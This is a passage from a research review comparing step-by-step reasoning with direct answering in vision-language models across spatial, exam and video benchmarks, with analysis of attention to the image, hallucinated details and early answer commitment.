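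Hidden reasoning also weakens the researchers' suggestion that these gaps are small because concise reasoning does less harm. They found that GPT-5-mini's traces were about 350 characters long, compared with about 3,600 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, but the 350 characters leave out any hidden reasoning that GPT-5-mini did before its reply. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response, so a repeat of the study could check this.

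### Tests with a stricter direct condition

In the direct condition of *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026), open models cannot reason before answering. The test adds "Answer: (" right after the question and picks the option letter to which the model gives the higher probability. In the CoT condition, ordinary models first write up to 512 tokens of reasoning, and the test then picks the letter the same way.

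On 2,850 two-option questions, reasoning significantly lowered the scores of six of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, and raised InternVL3.5-8B's score by 2.5 points. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 92.8% when it answered directly, without a reasoning trace, and 91.4% after its usual trace.

However, the question set exaggerates the general loss. It includes 500 computer-drawn scenes in which the front shape is always the larger one, so a model can often answer correctly just by choosing the larger shape. Without those scenes, only three of the eight models scored significantly lower with step-by-step reasoning, and one scored higher.

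Zhang also used 767 questions about natural images from BLINK and 3DSRBench. The seven ordinary models' scores changed by between −3.1 and +1.3 points, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero. These small totals combine effects in opposite directions. Across eight models, reasoning lowered scores by 7.2 points on BLINK's relative-depth questions and raised them by 8.6 points on 3DSRBench's height questions. Direct accuracy on the height questions was only around 50%, roughly what guessing would give, so it had little room to fall. Kancheti and colleagues found a similar split, in which CoT lowered BLINK scores for six of the seven open models and raised 3DSRBench scores for four.

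The two studies report very different scores for InternVL3-8B in the direct condition. Zhang found that it answered 85.5% of CV-Bench's depth questions correctly, while Kancheti and colleagues recorded only 57.1% on CV-Bench3D, where about half the questions are those depth questions. Their set-up may have missed many of its correct answers, which is another reason to give the model's row little weight.

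Reasoning helped some models even under the stricter test. Zhang built 1,600 questions about which of two overlapping shapes is in front, balanced so that neither a shape's size nor its height in the picture predicts the answer. Reasoning raised the scores of two reasoning-tuned models, MiMo-VL-7B-RL by 5.7 points and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking by 8.2.

Commercial models are harder to test this way. The six that Zhang tried still produced hidden reasoning tokens on 52% to 100% of direct questions, depending on the model and question set. Two of them, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, have a setting that removes those tokens entirely. On 576 harder questions about overlapping shapes, turning hidden reasoning on lowered Qwen3.8-Max's sensitivity from 1.76 to 1.50 and raised DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.56. Sensitivity measures how well a model tells the two depth orders apart, corrected for any bias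 towards one answer. Adding a CoT prompt on top of the default hidden reasoning did not significantly lower sensitivity in any of the six.

### Thinking modes on other spatial benchmarks

Several other benchmarks from 2026 show gains. *ViSTR-Bench* (2026) tests spatial reasoning about moving scenes. Turning on thinking raised GPT-5.4's score from 56.1% to 62.0% and Seed-2.0-Pro's from 56.8% to 60.1%, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 55.4% to 54.7%. The two gains are larger than most of the average losses Kancheti and colleagues found, and come from newer models.

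*Thinking in Structures* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning about structures governed by geometric constraints, found smaller gains. Gemini-3-Pro scored 27.1% at its low thinking level and 29.5% at its high level. The thinking release of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored 22.5%, compared with 20.6% for the separately trained instruct release. Accuracy was highest on questions where the models used a moderate number of tokens. Harder questions may lead to longer traces, so this pattern doesn't necessarily mean that long traces cause errors.

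Step-by-step reasoning also lowers some scores, particularly on tasks that require a model to combine views. *VIEW2SPACE* (2026) compared thinking with an explicit instruction to skip intermediate reasoning and found that thinking lowered accuracy on some tasks. The differences were clearest in the Qwen3-VL models, whose reasoning traces often became long and repetitive and ended without a decision. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), which uses streaming video, found that reasoning raised some of GLM-4.6V-Flash's scores and lowered others.

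More thinking did not fix such losses on BedBench, the benchmark of coloured cubes described earlier. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* varied the number of tokens that Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B could use for thinking. Their average accuracy at matching an object to its flat projections fell from 51.5% without thinking to 45.8% with a large token budget. Their average accuracy at counting an object's cubes fell from 37.4% to 19.8% at 4,096 tokens. Accuracy at counting colours rose from 49.0% to 59.2% at 2,048 tokens and then levelled off.

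Few of these comparisons document that thinking was actually off. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026), a broader test of visual reasoning, did so with a simple check. It set GPT-5.6-Sol's reasoning effort to "none" and confirmed in the usage records that the model produced zero reasoning tokens.

### Marking locations while reasoning

Kancheti and colleagues conclude that spatial tasks need reasoning tied more closely to the image. Two of their eight reasoning-tuned models already do this to some extent, with uneven results. ViGoRL writes image coordinates beside its reasoning steps. It had the highest CV-Bench3D score of the eight, 86.1% compared with the base model's 83.8%, but its overall average was 2 points below the base model's. TreeVGR, trained for visually grounded reasoning, scored 9.1 points above the base model on MindCube but 8.6 points below it on CV-Bench3D.

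*Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) reports a stronger result from training Gemma3-4B-IT to insert tags that mark image locations as it reasons. The best of the resulting models outperformed the much larger Gemma3-27B-IT on two spatial benchmarks, SpatialMQA and MultihopSpatial. They also clearly beat a version trained to reason in text alone, but that comparison may overstate the benefit of marking locations. The text-only model's replies grew steadily shorter during reinforcement learning, so its poor scores may be due to a problem in training.

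Asking an untrained model to write down locations is less promising. Zhang had seven models fill in a structured form with each object's name, its bounding box and which object was in front. On scenes where the front shape is always larger, five models used the form to regain 13 to 20 of the points they had lost with free reasoning. On scenes where size doesn't help, the entry for the front object was right only 50% to 73% of the time, and guessing would score 50%. The models could describe where the shapes were but still misjudge which one covered the other.

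## Do larger models gain more, and does the model family matter?

Larger models gain more from step-by-step reasoning in some comparisons and less in others, so size alone doesn't reliably predict whether it will help. When researchers add a CoT prompt to ordinary models, large or commercial models show most of the clear gains. In comparisons of thinking and non-thinking versions of a model, small models sometimes gain the most. Gains also differ between model families, partly because some models reason without being prompted to.

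Size here means the number of weights, so a 7B model has 7 billion. Companies rarely publish this number for commercial models, and it can be misleading even for open ones because some models use only part of their weights for each token. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* introduced the benchmark BedBench, on which one such model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, averaged 43.1% without thinking. Qwen3.5-27B, which has fewer weights but uses all of them, averaged 46.8%.

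### Stronger models gain more from a CoT prompt

*VisTW* (Tam, Pai and colleagues, 2025) compared two prompts on 26 models. One asked for reasoning steps and then an answer, and the other asked for the answer without intermediate steps. The 3,795 multiple-choice questions are in Traditional Chinese and come from Taiwanese exams in 21 subjects, at levels from primary school to veterinary medicine. Random guessing would score about 25%.

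Sixteen models scored higher with CoT and ten scored lower. The table shows pairs from six families, with the larger or more capable model first.

| Model | Direct prompt (%) | CoT prompt (%) | CoT gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 56.9 | 66.2 | +9.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.1 | 66.0 | +13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.3 | 50.2 | +6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.6 | 35.9 | +1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 40.4 | 41.2 | +0.8 |
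| Llama-3.2-11B | 33.5 | 32.6 | −0.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 35.2 | 34.5 | −0.7 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 34.5 | 32.9 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 32.7 | 31.8 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 25.9 | 27.8 | +1.9 |
| Breeze2-8B | 29.9 | 29.2 | −0.7 |
| Breeze2-3B | 26.7 | 29.7 | +3.0 |

The larger model gained more, or lost less, in the Qwen, Llama and InternVL pairs. The smaller model did so in the DeepSeek-VL2 and Breeze2 pairs, but all four of those models scored close to the guessing rate. The main results in *VisTW* list Qwen2.5-VL-72B at 54.1% with CoT, about 4 points above its score in this comparison, so its true gain may be larger than the 6.9 points measured here.

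Across the 26 models, a model's score without reasoning predicts its gain fairly well. The five models that gained most scored between 43% and 57% with the direct prompt, while the ten that lost points scored between 28% and 35%. Tam and colleagues suggest that the weaker models see less accurately, and that a longer reply gives them more chances to invent things. Missing knowledge could produce the same pattern, since reasoning can't supply a fact about animal anatomy that the model never learned. The losses were small under either explanation, with no model losing more than 1.6 points.

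Model family still matters among models with similar direct-prompt scores. GPT-4o-mini and InternVL2.5-8B scored 35.0% and 35.2% with the direct prompt, but with CoT, GPT-4o-mini gained 5.9 points and InternVL2.5-8B lost 0.7. Llama-3.2-90B gained far less than Qwen2.5-VL-72B, although it is larger and its direct-prompt score was only 3 points lower.

### A CoT prompt adds little to a model that already reasons

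Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *MME-Reasoning* that the Qwen2.5-VL models scored lower with a CoT prompt than without one. The benchmark has 1,188 logic questions, including figure series, Sudoku and chess problems. It excludes questions that a model could answer by recognition alone or that need knowledge beyond school level.

| Model | No CoT prompt (%) | CoT prompt (%) | CoT gain (points) |
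|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.8 | 24.7 | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33.2 | 32.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 34.1 | 33.0 | −1.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.4 | 25.2 | −1.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 28.4 | 32.7 | +4.3 |
| InternVL3-78B | 32.1 | 32.9 | +0.8 |

For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the CoT gain is therefore +6.9 points in one study and −1.1 in the other. The studies used different questions and different conditions without CoT. Tam and colleagues told the model to skip the reasoning, whereas Yuan and colleagues simply did not ask for it. Qwen2.5-VL models tend to reason anyway. The 7B version's replies averaged 443 tokens on this benchmark, far more than an answer needs. Adding "Let's think step by step" barely lengthened the Qwen replies, so these three losses mostly measure the effect of an extra sentence in the prompt.

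InternVL3 models usually answer directly, and the CoT prompt made their replies much longer, so their results come closer to comparing reasoning with no reasoning. Yuan and colleagues suggest that larger models can write reasoning good enough to help, but small ones can't yet. Jin and colleagues saw a similar split on logic puzzles, where CoT raised the scores of larger models and lowered those of smaller ones.

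However, the InternVL3 gains do not rise steadily with size. With CoT, the 38B and 78B models scored almost the same, 32.7% and 32.9%. The 38B model gained more because it had scored 3.7 points lower without CoT. Both scored far below a human expert, who got 83.4% on a quarter of the questions. With CoT, the 8B model answered about 14 fewer questions correctly. It gained 3.1 points on deductive questions but lost 4.6 points on abductive ones, which require proposing an explanation and testing it.

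The two families also received different CoT prompts. InternVL3's was much longer and included instructions to use a set format for the last line, avoid repeating steps indefinitely, and guess if unsure. Those instructions could account for part of the difference between the families, particularly for a model that would otherwise leave hard questions unanswered.

### Small models can gain most from a thinking mode

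Bi, Bellos and colleagues (2025), in *When to Think and When to Look*, found the opposite relation to model size. They tested Qwen3-VL at 4B, 8B and 32B and InternVL3.5 at 4B and 8B on the validation questions of the college-level benchmark MMMU. Each model answered every question ten times with reasoning, using up to 32,768 tokens per reply, and ten times without.

Reasoning raised average accuracy at every model size, but the relative gains shrank as the models grew. Qwen3-VL-4B with thinking could match or beat InternVL3.5-8B without it. Among the thinking versions of Qwen3-VL, larger models still scored higher, with 67.0% at 4B, 70.3% at 8B and 75.3% at 32B.

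The same gain in points is a larger relative gain for a model that starts low. Five points are a 10% improvement on a score of 50% but only about 7% on a score of 70%. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from measuring gains in relative terms. In *VisTW*, however, the weakest models gained almost nothing, even in relative terms.

Part of this conflict probably arises because Bi and colleagues tested the two families differently. For Qwen3-VL, they compared separately trained releases, which the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also lists in separate tables as Instruct and Thinking models. For InternVL3.5, they kept the same weights and only prompted the model to reason. A 4B model trained on long reasoning may write useful traces that an ordinary 4B model can't write when prompted, so the two families' gains are not quite comparable.

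### The subject can matter more than the size

The average gains on MMMU varied by subject. Thinking helped mainly where questions involve calculation or several steps, including physics, mathematics, engineering, chemistry and the more numerical parts of finance. It did not consistently improve scores in literature, history, art, music, sociology or psychology. Bi and colleagues suggest that these subjects depend more on recognition and recall, so a longer chain mainly adds noise. In one of their examples, the 32B thinking model failed all ten times, while the instruct model gave the right answer in a single token.

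Size did not fully decide the outcome within a subject either. InternVL3.5-4B improved in many numerical subjects, while InternVL3.5-8B got worse in some science and business ones. Bi and colleagues report the subject results as z-scores, which show how far a model is above or below the average of all tested variants, so readers can tell which version did better in a subject but not by how many percentage points.

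At 8B and 32B, the direct versions often matched or beat the thinking versions in the recognition subjects on pass@10, which counts a question as solved if at least one of ten answers is correct. Varied answers can raise this score. For example, a model guessing independently among four options would be right at least once in ten tries 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94). Bi and colleagues found that thinking made results more stable, which may itself lower pass@10. Average accuracy is therefore better evidence, and in these subjects it shows no consistent gain from thinking, but less sign of a loss than pass@10 does.

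*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* also found that the effect depends on the task, in models with 3B to 9B parameters. GPT-4o marked failures in each reply, such as an invalid inference or a detail that isn't in the image. The researchers calculated how often a model still reached the correct answer after at least one failure.

| Benchmark | Thinking models (%) | Instruct models (%) |
|---|---|---|
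| VisualPuzzles (visual logic) | 23.0 | 8.4 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9 | 47.5 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 32.9 | 33.8 |

The thinking models recovered from mistakes almost three times as often on visual puzzles, but no more often on the other two benchmarks. A gain on MMMU would then have to come from making fewer mistakes, and the researchers did find fewer failures on knowledge-heavy tasks. The recovery rates need some caution because the failures include "lucky guesses", which are correct answers with wrong reasoning. Every lucky guess counts as a recovery by definition, so a model that guesses well has a higher rate.

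### Nine pairs on one video benchmark

*OVO-S-Bench* allows a comparison of several families and sizes on the same questions. It has 1,680 multiple-choice questions about space in long videos, filmed mostly from the point of view of someone moving around. The models in this comparison saw up to 128 frames from before the moment of the question. The benchmark has four levels, which cover:

- what is in view now
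- what the camera saw earlier
- imagined changes and routes
- the layout of the whole area

The table shows the gain from thinking in percentage points. The overall figure is the average of the four levels.

| Model | In view now | Seen earlier | Changes and routes | Whole layout | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −4.9 | +4.3 | −6.1 | +1.5 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.1 | +9.4 | +4.3 | +10.0 | +6.7 |
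| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.5 | +6.3 | +1.5 | +10.0 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −1.8 | +0.1 | −4.1 | −4.3 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.8 | +3.5 | +2.3 | −1.2 | +1.0 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | −1.3 | +6.0 | −1.8 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | −7.7 | +1.7 | +3.2 | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | +1.7 | −1.1 | −2.2 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | +3.2 | +5.2 | −0.3 | +4.5 | +3.2 |

The smallest Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-VL models lost accuracy with thinking, while the larger ones gained. The gain did not keep rising with size, since Qwen3.5-9B gained more than Qwen3.5-27B. InternVL-3.5 barely changed overall at either size. Model family mattered about as much as size. The three Qwen3.5 models gained 3.2 points on average, while the two Qwen3-VL models lost an average of 0.8.

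Qwen3-VL-4B was one of the small models that gained clearly from thinking on MMMU, but it lost 2.5 points on *OVO-S-Bench*. Both studies compared thinking and non-thinking versions of the model, so the tasks are a more likely reason for the change than the type of comparison. A college physics question has steps that a model can write out, while many questions in *OVO-S-Bench* depend on judging distances or directions in the frames.

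An overall gain of zero also depends on the mix of questions. InternVL-3.5-38B lost 7.7 points on questions about the current view and gained on every other level. It would have shown a clear loss on a benchmark with only current-view questions and a modest gain on one without them. Across the nine pairs, thinking lowered scores on the current view by an average of 1.0 point and raised scores on what the camera had seen earlier by an average of 3.9 points.

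Model size and thinking helped with different kinds of questions on this benchmark. Without thinking, InternVL-3.5 scored 20.3 points higher on questions about the current view at 241B than at 1B. On questions about the layout of the whole area, it gained only 0.8 points between 4B and 241B. Thinking raised the layout scores of Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B by 10 points each, but it lowered the scores of four models from other families. Larger models may be better at interpreting the current frame, while a written trace can help some models combine information from many frames.

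Thinking can make up for a large difference in size, at least in the Qwen3.5 family. Qwen3.5-9B scored 45.9% without thinking. Thinking added 6.7 points, bringing it to 52.6%, slightly above the 52.1% that the 397B version scored without thinking.

The BedBench results only partly match this division. Scaling Qwen3.5 from 0.8B to 27B, with thinking off, raised accuracy by 18 to 42 points on six of the 13 tasks. Two of the six, counting colours and checking whether an object fits in a container, were also the two tasks that gained most from thinking. On another of the six, counting an object's visible floors, thinking lowered the average score. Neither size nor thinking made models reliable at giving the exact number of cubes of each colour.

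### How the developer trained the model

Models from the same family can score differently because of their reasoning training. Three of the reasoning-tuned models discussed earlier started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 26.8% on *MME-Reasoning* without a CoT prompt. VL-Rethinker-7B scored 2.5 points higher than the base model, Vision-R1-7B scored 2.8 points lower, and R1-Onevision-7B scored 4.3 points lower. The 6.8-point gap between the best and worst of the three is larger than any gain or loss from a CoT prompt in the same study.

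The same training method can also have different effects at different sizes. VL-Rethinker scored 2.5 points above the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL model at 7B and 1.7 points above it at 72B. MM-Eureka scored 1.4 points above the ordinary model at 7B but 2.6 points below it at 32B. The larger model did not gain more from reasoning training with either method, though two methods are too few to establish a trend.

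The measured gain can depend heavily on which model is used as the baseline. Yuan and colleagues report a gain of 1.1 points for QVQ-72B-Preview on *MME-Reasoning*, comparing its 35.2% with the 34.1% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Jin and colleagues paired QVQ with the older Qwen2-VL-72B, which scored 27.5% on *MME-Reasoning*, and that pairing would make the gain 7.7 points. The first comparison is useful for checking whether QVQ beats the newer ordinary model, while the second is a better guide to what reasoning training added to the older one.

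Gains from commercial thinking modes varied just as widely. On *MME-Reasoning*, thinking raised Seed1.5-VL from 47.5% to 59.9% but Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 33.3% to 34.1%. Seed1.5-VL gained 20.7 points on questions that needed planning and exploration but 3.2 on those about space and time. InternVL3-38B differs from Seed1.5-VL in size, family and type of reasoning, but it also improved least on space and time. It gained nothing there with its CoT prompt, compared with 5 to 7 points on each of the other four abilities.

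### Room for improvement

Differences in starting scores may explain why some of the results on size conflict. If so, models with middling scores would gain the most, because a model that mostly guesses has little correct knowledge or perception for its reasoning to build on, and one that already answers nearly everything correctly has few mistakes left to fix. Most of the small open models in *VisTW* scored close to chance, while the small Qwen3-VL models scored well above it on MMMU.

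The commercial models that Kelly and colleagues tested only partly fit this account. Extra effort helped Claude Haiku 5.5 far more than the more capable Claude Fable 5.2, which had less room to improve, and it barely improved Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's very low vision score. But it lowered the vision score of Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which started in the middle of the range.

On *OVO-S-Bench*, the 4B and 9B Qwen3.5 models scored almost the same without thinking, 45.4% and 45.9%. Thinking lowered the 4B model's score by 1.3 points and raised the 9B model's by 6.7, a difference that their starting scores cannot explain. The 9B model may write better reasoning, or the 4B model may have run out of tokens more often, since many of the wrong replies from Qwen3.5 models reached the thinking limit without giving an answer.

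## Why can reasoning make a model read an image less well?

The best-supported explanation is that a model relies more and more on its own text as it reasons. It carries early misreadings forward and sometimes adds details it did not get from the image. Experiments that change the image, the text or the model's attention support this explanation. The simpler idea that reasoning fails because attention to the image fades has weaker support, since a model often no longer needs the image once it has read it.

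### Where reasoning traces go wrong

In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to sort the wrong answers of the reasoning-tuned model Vision-R1 by cause. GPT-5 attributed 55.23% to perception errors, such as misread charts, 33.05% to faulty logic and the rest to missing or false knowledge. Some of the reasoning traces with perception errors would have led to the right answer if they had stopped earlier.

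Jin and colleagues compared the two abilities more directly by splitting mathematics and logic problems into visual sub-questions, such as whether two shapes are similar, and textual ones, such as solving an equation taken from the figure. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual sub-questions. Across models, scores on the full problems also correlated more closely with scores on the visual sub-questions than with scores on the textual ones.

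Both analyses find that models are weak at the visual steps, but neither shows that reasoning caused the errors. A model could be poor at those steps whether or not it reasons in writing.

### How attention shifts to the text

The language model receives an image as hundreds or thousands of tokens. When it writes a new token, it gives each earlier token, whether from the image, the question or its own text, a weight called attention. The model has many attention heads, which each calculate their own set of weights, and the weights in each head add up to 1.

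Each token that a model writes takes up some of its attention, while the number of image tokens stays the same. If a model spread its attention evenly over 1,000 image tokens and 100 question tokens, the image would receive 91% of it at the start of the reply. After 3,000 tokens of reasoning, the image would receive 24%. Real models do not spread their attention evenly, but the example shows that some decline is to be expected even in a model that is working properly.

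The shift can do harm when the text contains a mistake. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed seven objects for a scene of nine. In later steps, the model can reuse the 7 from the text without going back to the image.

Tian and colleagues call the decline in a model's attention to the image "visual forgetting". In one example from the mathematics benchmark MathVerse, Vision-R1's attention to the image fell to almost nothing by the end of its reasoning trace. Jin and colleagues saw a similar shift in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) also links longer reasoning to weaker use of image tokens.

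The wording also changes over the course of a trace. Jin and colleagues divided each trace into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark visual rechecking, where the model questions what it saw ("Let me double-check the image"), and verbal rechecking, where it questions its argument. Verbal rechecking rose until about the middle of the trace and then fell, while visual rechecking declined steadily. This could be sensible, since a solver might read a figure first and check the algebra later, and it becomes a problem only if the first reading was wrong.

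All of this evidence is correlational, so Tian and colleagues also intervened at four points in each trace, either inserting the image again or adding a sentence such as "I need to see the image". Both changes sharply raised attention to the image. Inserting the image again raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning, and the added sentences helped less. These gains support their explanation, but they are small for a factor they call the fundamental cause.

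### Training a model to keep using the image

Tian and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL models with a method they call Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO). Ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind rewards a trace for a correct final answer in the right format. VAPO adds a test of perception along the way:

1. GPT-5 writes true and false claims about each training image without seeing the question.
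2. The training program cuts the model's trace at 20 random points and asks at each one whether a claim is true.
3. The model earns an extra reward for correct judgements, but only if its final answer is also correct.

The last condition stops the model from earning the extra reward with a very short trace and a wrong answer. A check at position a in a trace of length T has weight exp(1.5a/T), so a check at the end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start.

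The resulting 7B model averaged 51.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.1% for Vision-R1. It averaged 63.1% on four general benchmarks, compared with 59.9% for Vision-R1. Its attention to the image fell more slowly, and its accuracy kept rising until the end of the reasoning trace.

Different teams trained these models on different data, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of the perception reward. A better test varied only the number of checks, and average accuracy rose as that number went from zero (ordinary training) to 20. This is good evidence that practice at reading the image partway through its reasoning helps a model, although it doesn't show that higher attention was the reason.

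### Why low attention need not cause errors

Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) tested the attention account directly in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*. In the eight models they studied, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined. Deleting every image token from the model's memory partway through its reply reduced accuracy very little, even when those tokens made up as much as 59% of the input tokens.

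A model can do this because it keeps the representations of the question and of its own words that it computed while the image was still available. Low attention to the image late in a trace may therefore mean that the model already has the visual information it needs. Replies in these tests were limited to 2,048 tokens, so the result is weaker evidence about traces many times longer.

Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, suggest that where the model's attention falls matters more than how much attention the image gets. They tested Qwen3.5-4B in thinking mode on questions about small details in large photographs. Such a photograph can take up about 8,100 image tokens, and an object like a kite covers only a handful of them. When they gave the model only the image tokens from the relevant region, it scored 60.7%, about the same as the 60.1% it scored with the full image.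 With an equal area of other tokens, it scored 38.0%. The encoder had therefore captured the detail, and the difficulty was in picking it out.

A few attention heads do most of the picking out of the relevant region. Switching off four of them lowered the score by 13.2 points more than switching off four random heads in the same layers. As the reasoning trace went on, the share of these heads' image attention that fell on the relevant region dropped by a quarter. Increasing the total attention to the image did not help, but training the heads to focus on each object as the trace mentioned it raised the score by 1.8 points over otherwise identical training and made the model's output 20% shorter.

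### Filling gaps from expectation

A model can also describe what an image would usually show rather than what it does show. Kancheti and colleagues tested this by replacing every image in their 13 spatial benchmarks with a plain grey one. Random guessing among the original answer options would score 38.83%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored close to that with either prompt, while seven of the eight reasoning-tuned models scored between 41% and 45%. Those seven models could sometimes work out the likely answer from the question and options alone.

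The researchers then added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was always the correct answer. The table shows how often each model chose it.

| Model | Chose "cannot determine" (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, base prompt | 76.41 |
| VL-Rethinker | 47.73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CoT prompt | 43.40 |
| ThinkLite | 36.00 |
| ViGoRL | 30.95 |
| Vision-G1 | 25.28 |
| TreeVGR | 11.35 |
| R1-Onevision | 11.22 |
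| Vision-R1 | 7.29 |
| GThinker | 5.55 |

The two Qwen2.5-VL-7B rows are the most informative, because only the prompt differs between them. Asking for reasoning cut the share of correct refusals by 33 percentage points. One of ViGoRL's traces shows how a model can invent details to support an answer. When asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, ViGoRL placed the cave entrance at the bottom of the grey image, below the trees, and gave coordinates for it.

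The reasoning-tuned models' low figures may also come from their training, which usually rewards picking an answer to a question that has one. This could discourage refusal even if the model invents no details. A grey image is also an extreme case. The test shows that reasoning makes a model more willing to answer without visual evidence, but not how often this happens with a clear photograph.

Jin and colleagues ran a less extreme version, covering only the critical part of each image with a mosaic. Reasoning models did more rechecking of both kinds but seldom declined to answer. In one example, however, OpenAI's o3 zoomed in on the covered area, concluded that the detail was missing and declined to answer.

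### Settling on an answer early

If a model's answer is effectively settled before it starts to reason, the reasoning trace is of little use. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, from June 2026, examines this possibility on ChartQA, on the spatial benchmark CV-Bench and on CLEVR, which asks about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Chain-of-thought reasoning lowered both models' scores on all three benchmarks.

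| Benchmark | Model | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | CoT gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.44 | 79.23 | −4.21 |
| ChartQA | InternVL3.5-4B | 86.25 | 82.33 | −3.92 |
| CLEVR | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.25 | 85.71 | −0.54 |
| CLEVR | InternVL3.5-4B | 65.50 | 65.17 | −0.33 |
| CV-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.75 | 66.96 | −3.79 |
| CV-Bench | InternVL3.5-4B | 61.82 | 59.82 | −2.00 |

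The CLEVR losses amount to about 11 and 7 questions out of 2,000, so they may not reflect a real effect.

The researchers measured commitment by cutting each trace after every step, adding "Therefore the answer is" and recording the probability the model gave to the correct answer. They combined these probabilities into one score per trace, which is high when the model becomes confident early. On ChartQA, Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.939 at 3B and 0.765 at 7B, and InternVL3.5 scored 0.893 at 4B and 0.238 at 8B. The smaller model scored higher in all three families tested and on all three benchmarks.

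Early commitment better explains why CoT fails to raise accuracy than why CoT lowers it. If the answer were fixed before the trace began, the direct and CoT scores would be about the same. For CoT to lower accuracy, something in the trace must move the model away from a correct initial answer. The measure also follows confidence in the correct answer, so a high value can simply mean that the model read the image well at the start.

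The researchers tested their account by changing how models learn from written reasoning. Their method penalises high confidence in the answer during the first half of the trace and rewards attention to the image throughout. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on CLEVR with each part separately:

- Ordinary training on reasoning traces gave 84.2%.
- Adding the penalty for early confidence gave 84.7%.
- Adding the reward for image attention gave 85.6%.
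- Adding both gave 86.5%.

The early-confidence part raised the score by half a point, or about ten questions, and the image-attention part contributed more. With both parts, CoT overtook direct answering on CLEVR in five of the six models. On ChartQA, direct answering stayed ahead in all six, by 0.3 to 3.1 points.

A masking test gives further evidence that the new training made the models' answers depend more on the relevant part of the image, as well as raising attention readings. The test hid the part of the image needed to answer each of 500 questions that all the compared models had answered correctly. On the CLEVR questions, confidence in the original answer fell by 59.85 points with the new training and by 28.05 with ordinary training.

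### Saying "let me check" without checking

Reasoning traces often include phrases such as "let me check the figure again". In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models actually look at the image again after such phrases. They built 800 pairs of similar images, each with a question whose answer differs between the two images. After a model had reasoned about one image, they added a phrase such as "Wait, let me check the image again", swapped in the other image and let the model continue.

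A model that rechecked the image should give the new answer, but most models did not. The table compares each model's usual accuracy on the second image with its accuracy after the swap.

| Model | Usual accuracy (%) | After the swap (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 79.6 | 61.8 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 84.9 | 36.6 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 19.9 |
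| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 48.6 | 29.4 | 19.3 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | 50.4 | 28.6 | 21.8 |

The drop was much larger for the thinking versions of Qwen3-VL, but OpenVLThinker did only slightly worse than its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The wording that the researchers added did not cause the drop, because accuracy was about the same or lower when they made the swap at a point where the model had written such a phrase itself.

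The models could still read the new image. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking recovered from 34.1% to 85.4% when the user asked it to check again in a new message, even with its whole earlier trace still in its context. In one layer of that model, the average attention score for the image rose from 0.65 to 2.85 after the user's request, and from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own phrase. The phrase brought some attention back to the image, but too little to change most answers.

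Accuracy also fell steadily as Shi and colleagues kept more of the first trace before swapping the image. The longer traces contained more conclusions about the old image, so this result does not show that length alone lowers accuracy.

Their most direct intervention doubled the attention weights on image tokens after the swap, which raised accuracy by 18.2 points for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and by 7.9 points for the Instruct version. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that more attention to the image does not help, but the tasks differ. After a swap, the text contradicts the image, so almost any shift towards the image is useful, whereas finding a kite in a large photograph requires attention to the right spot.

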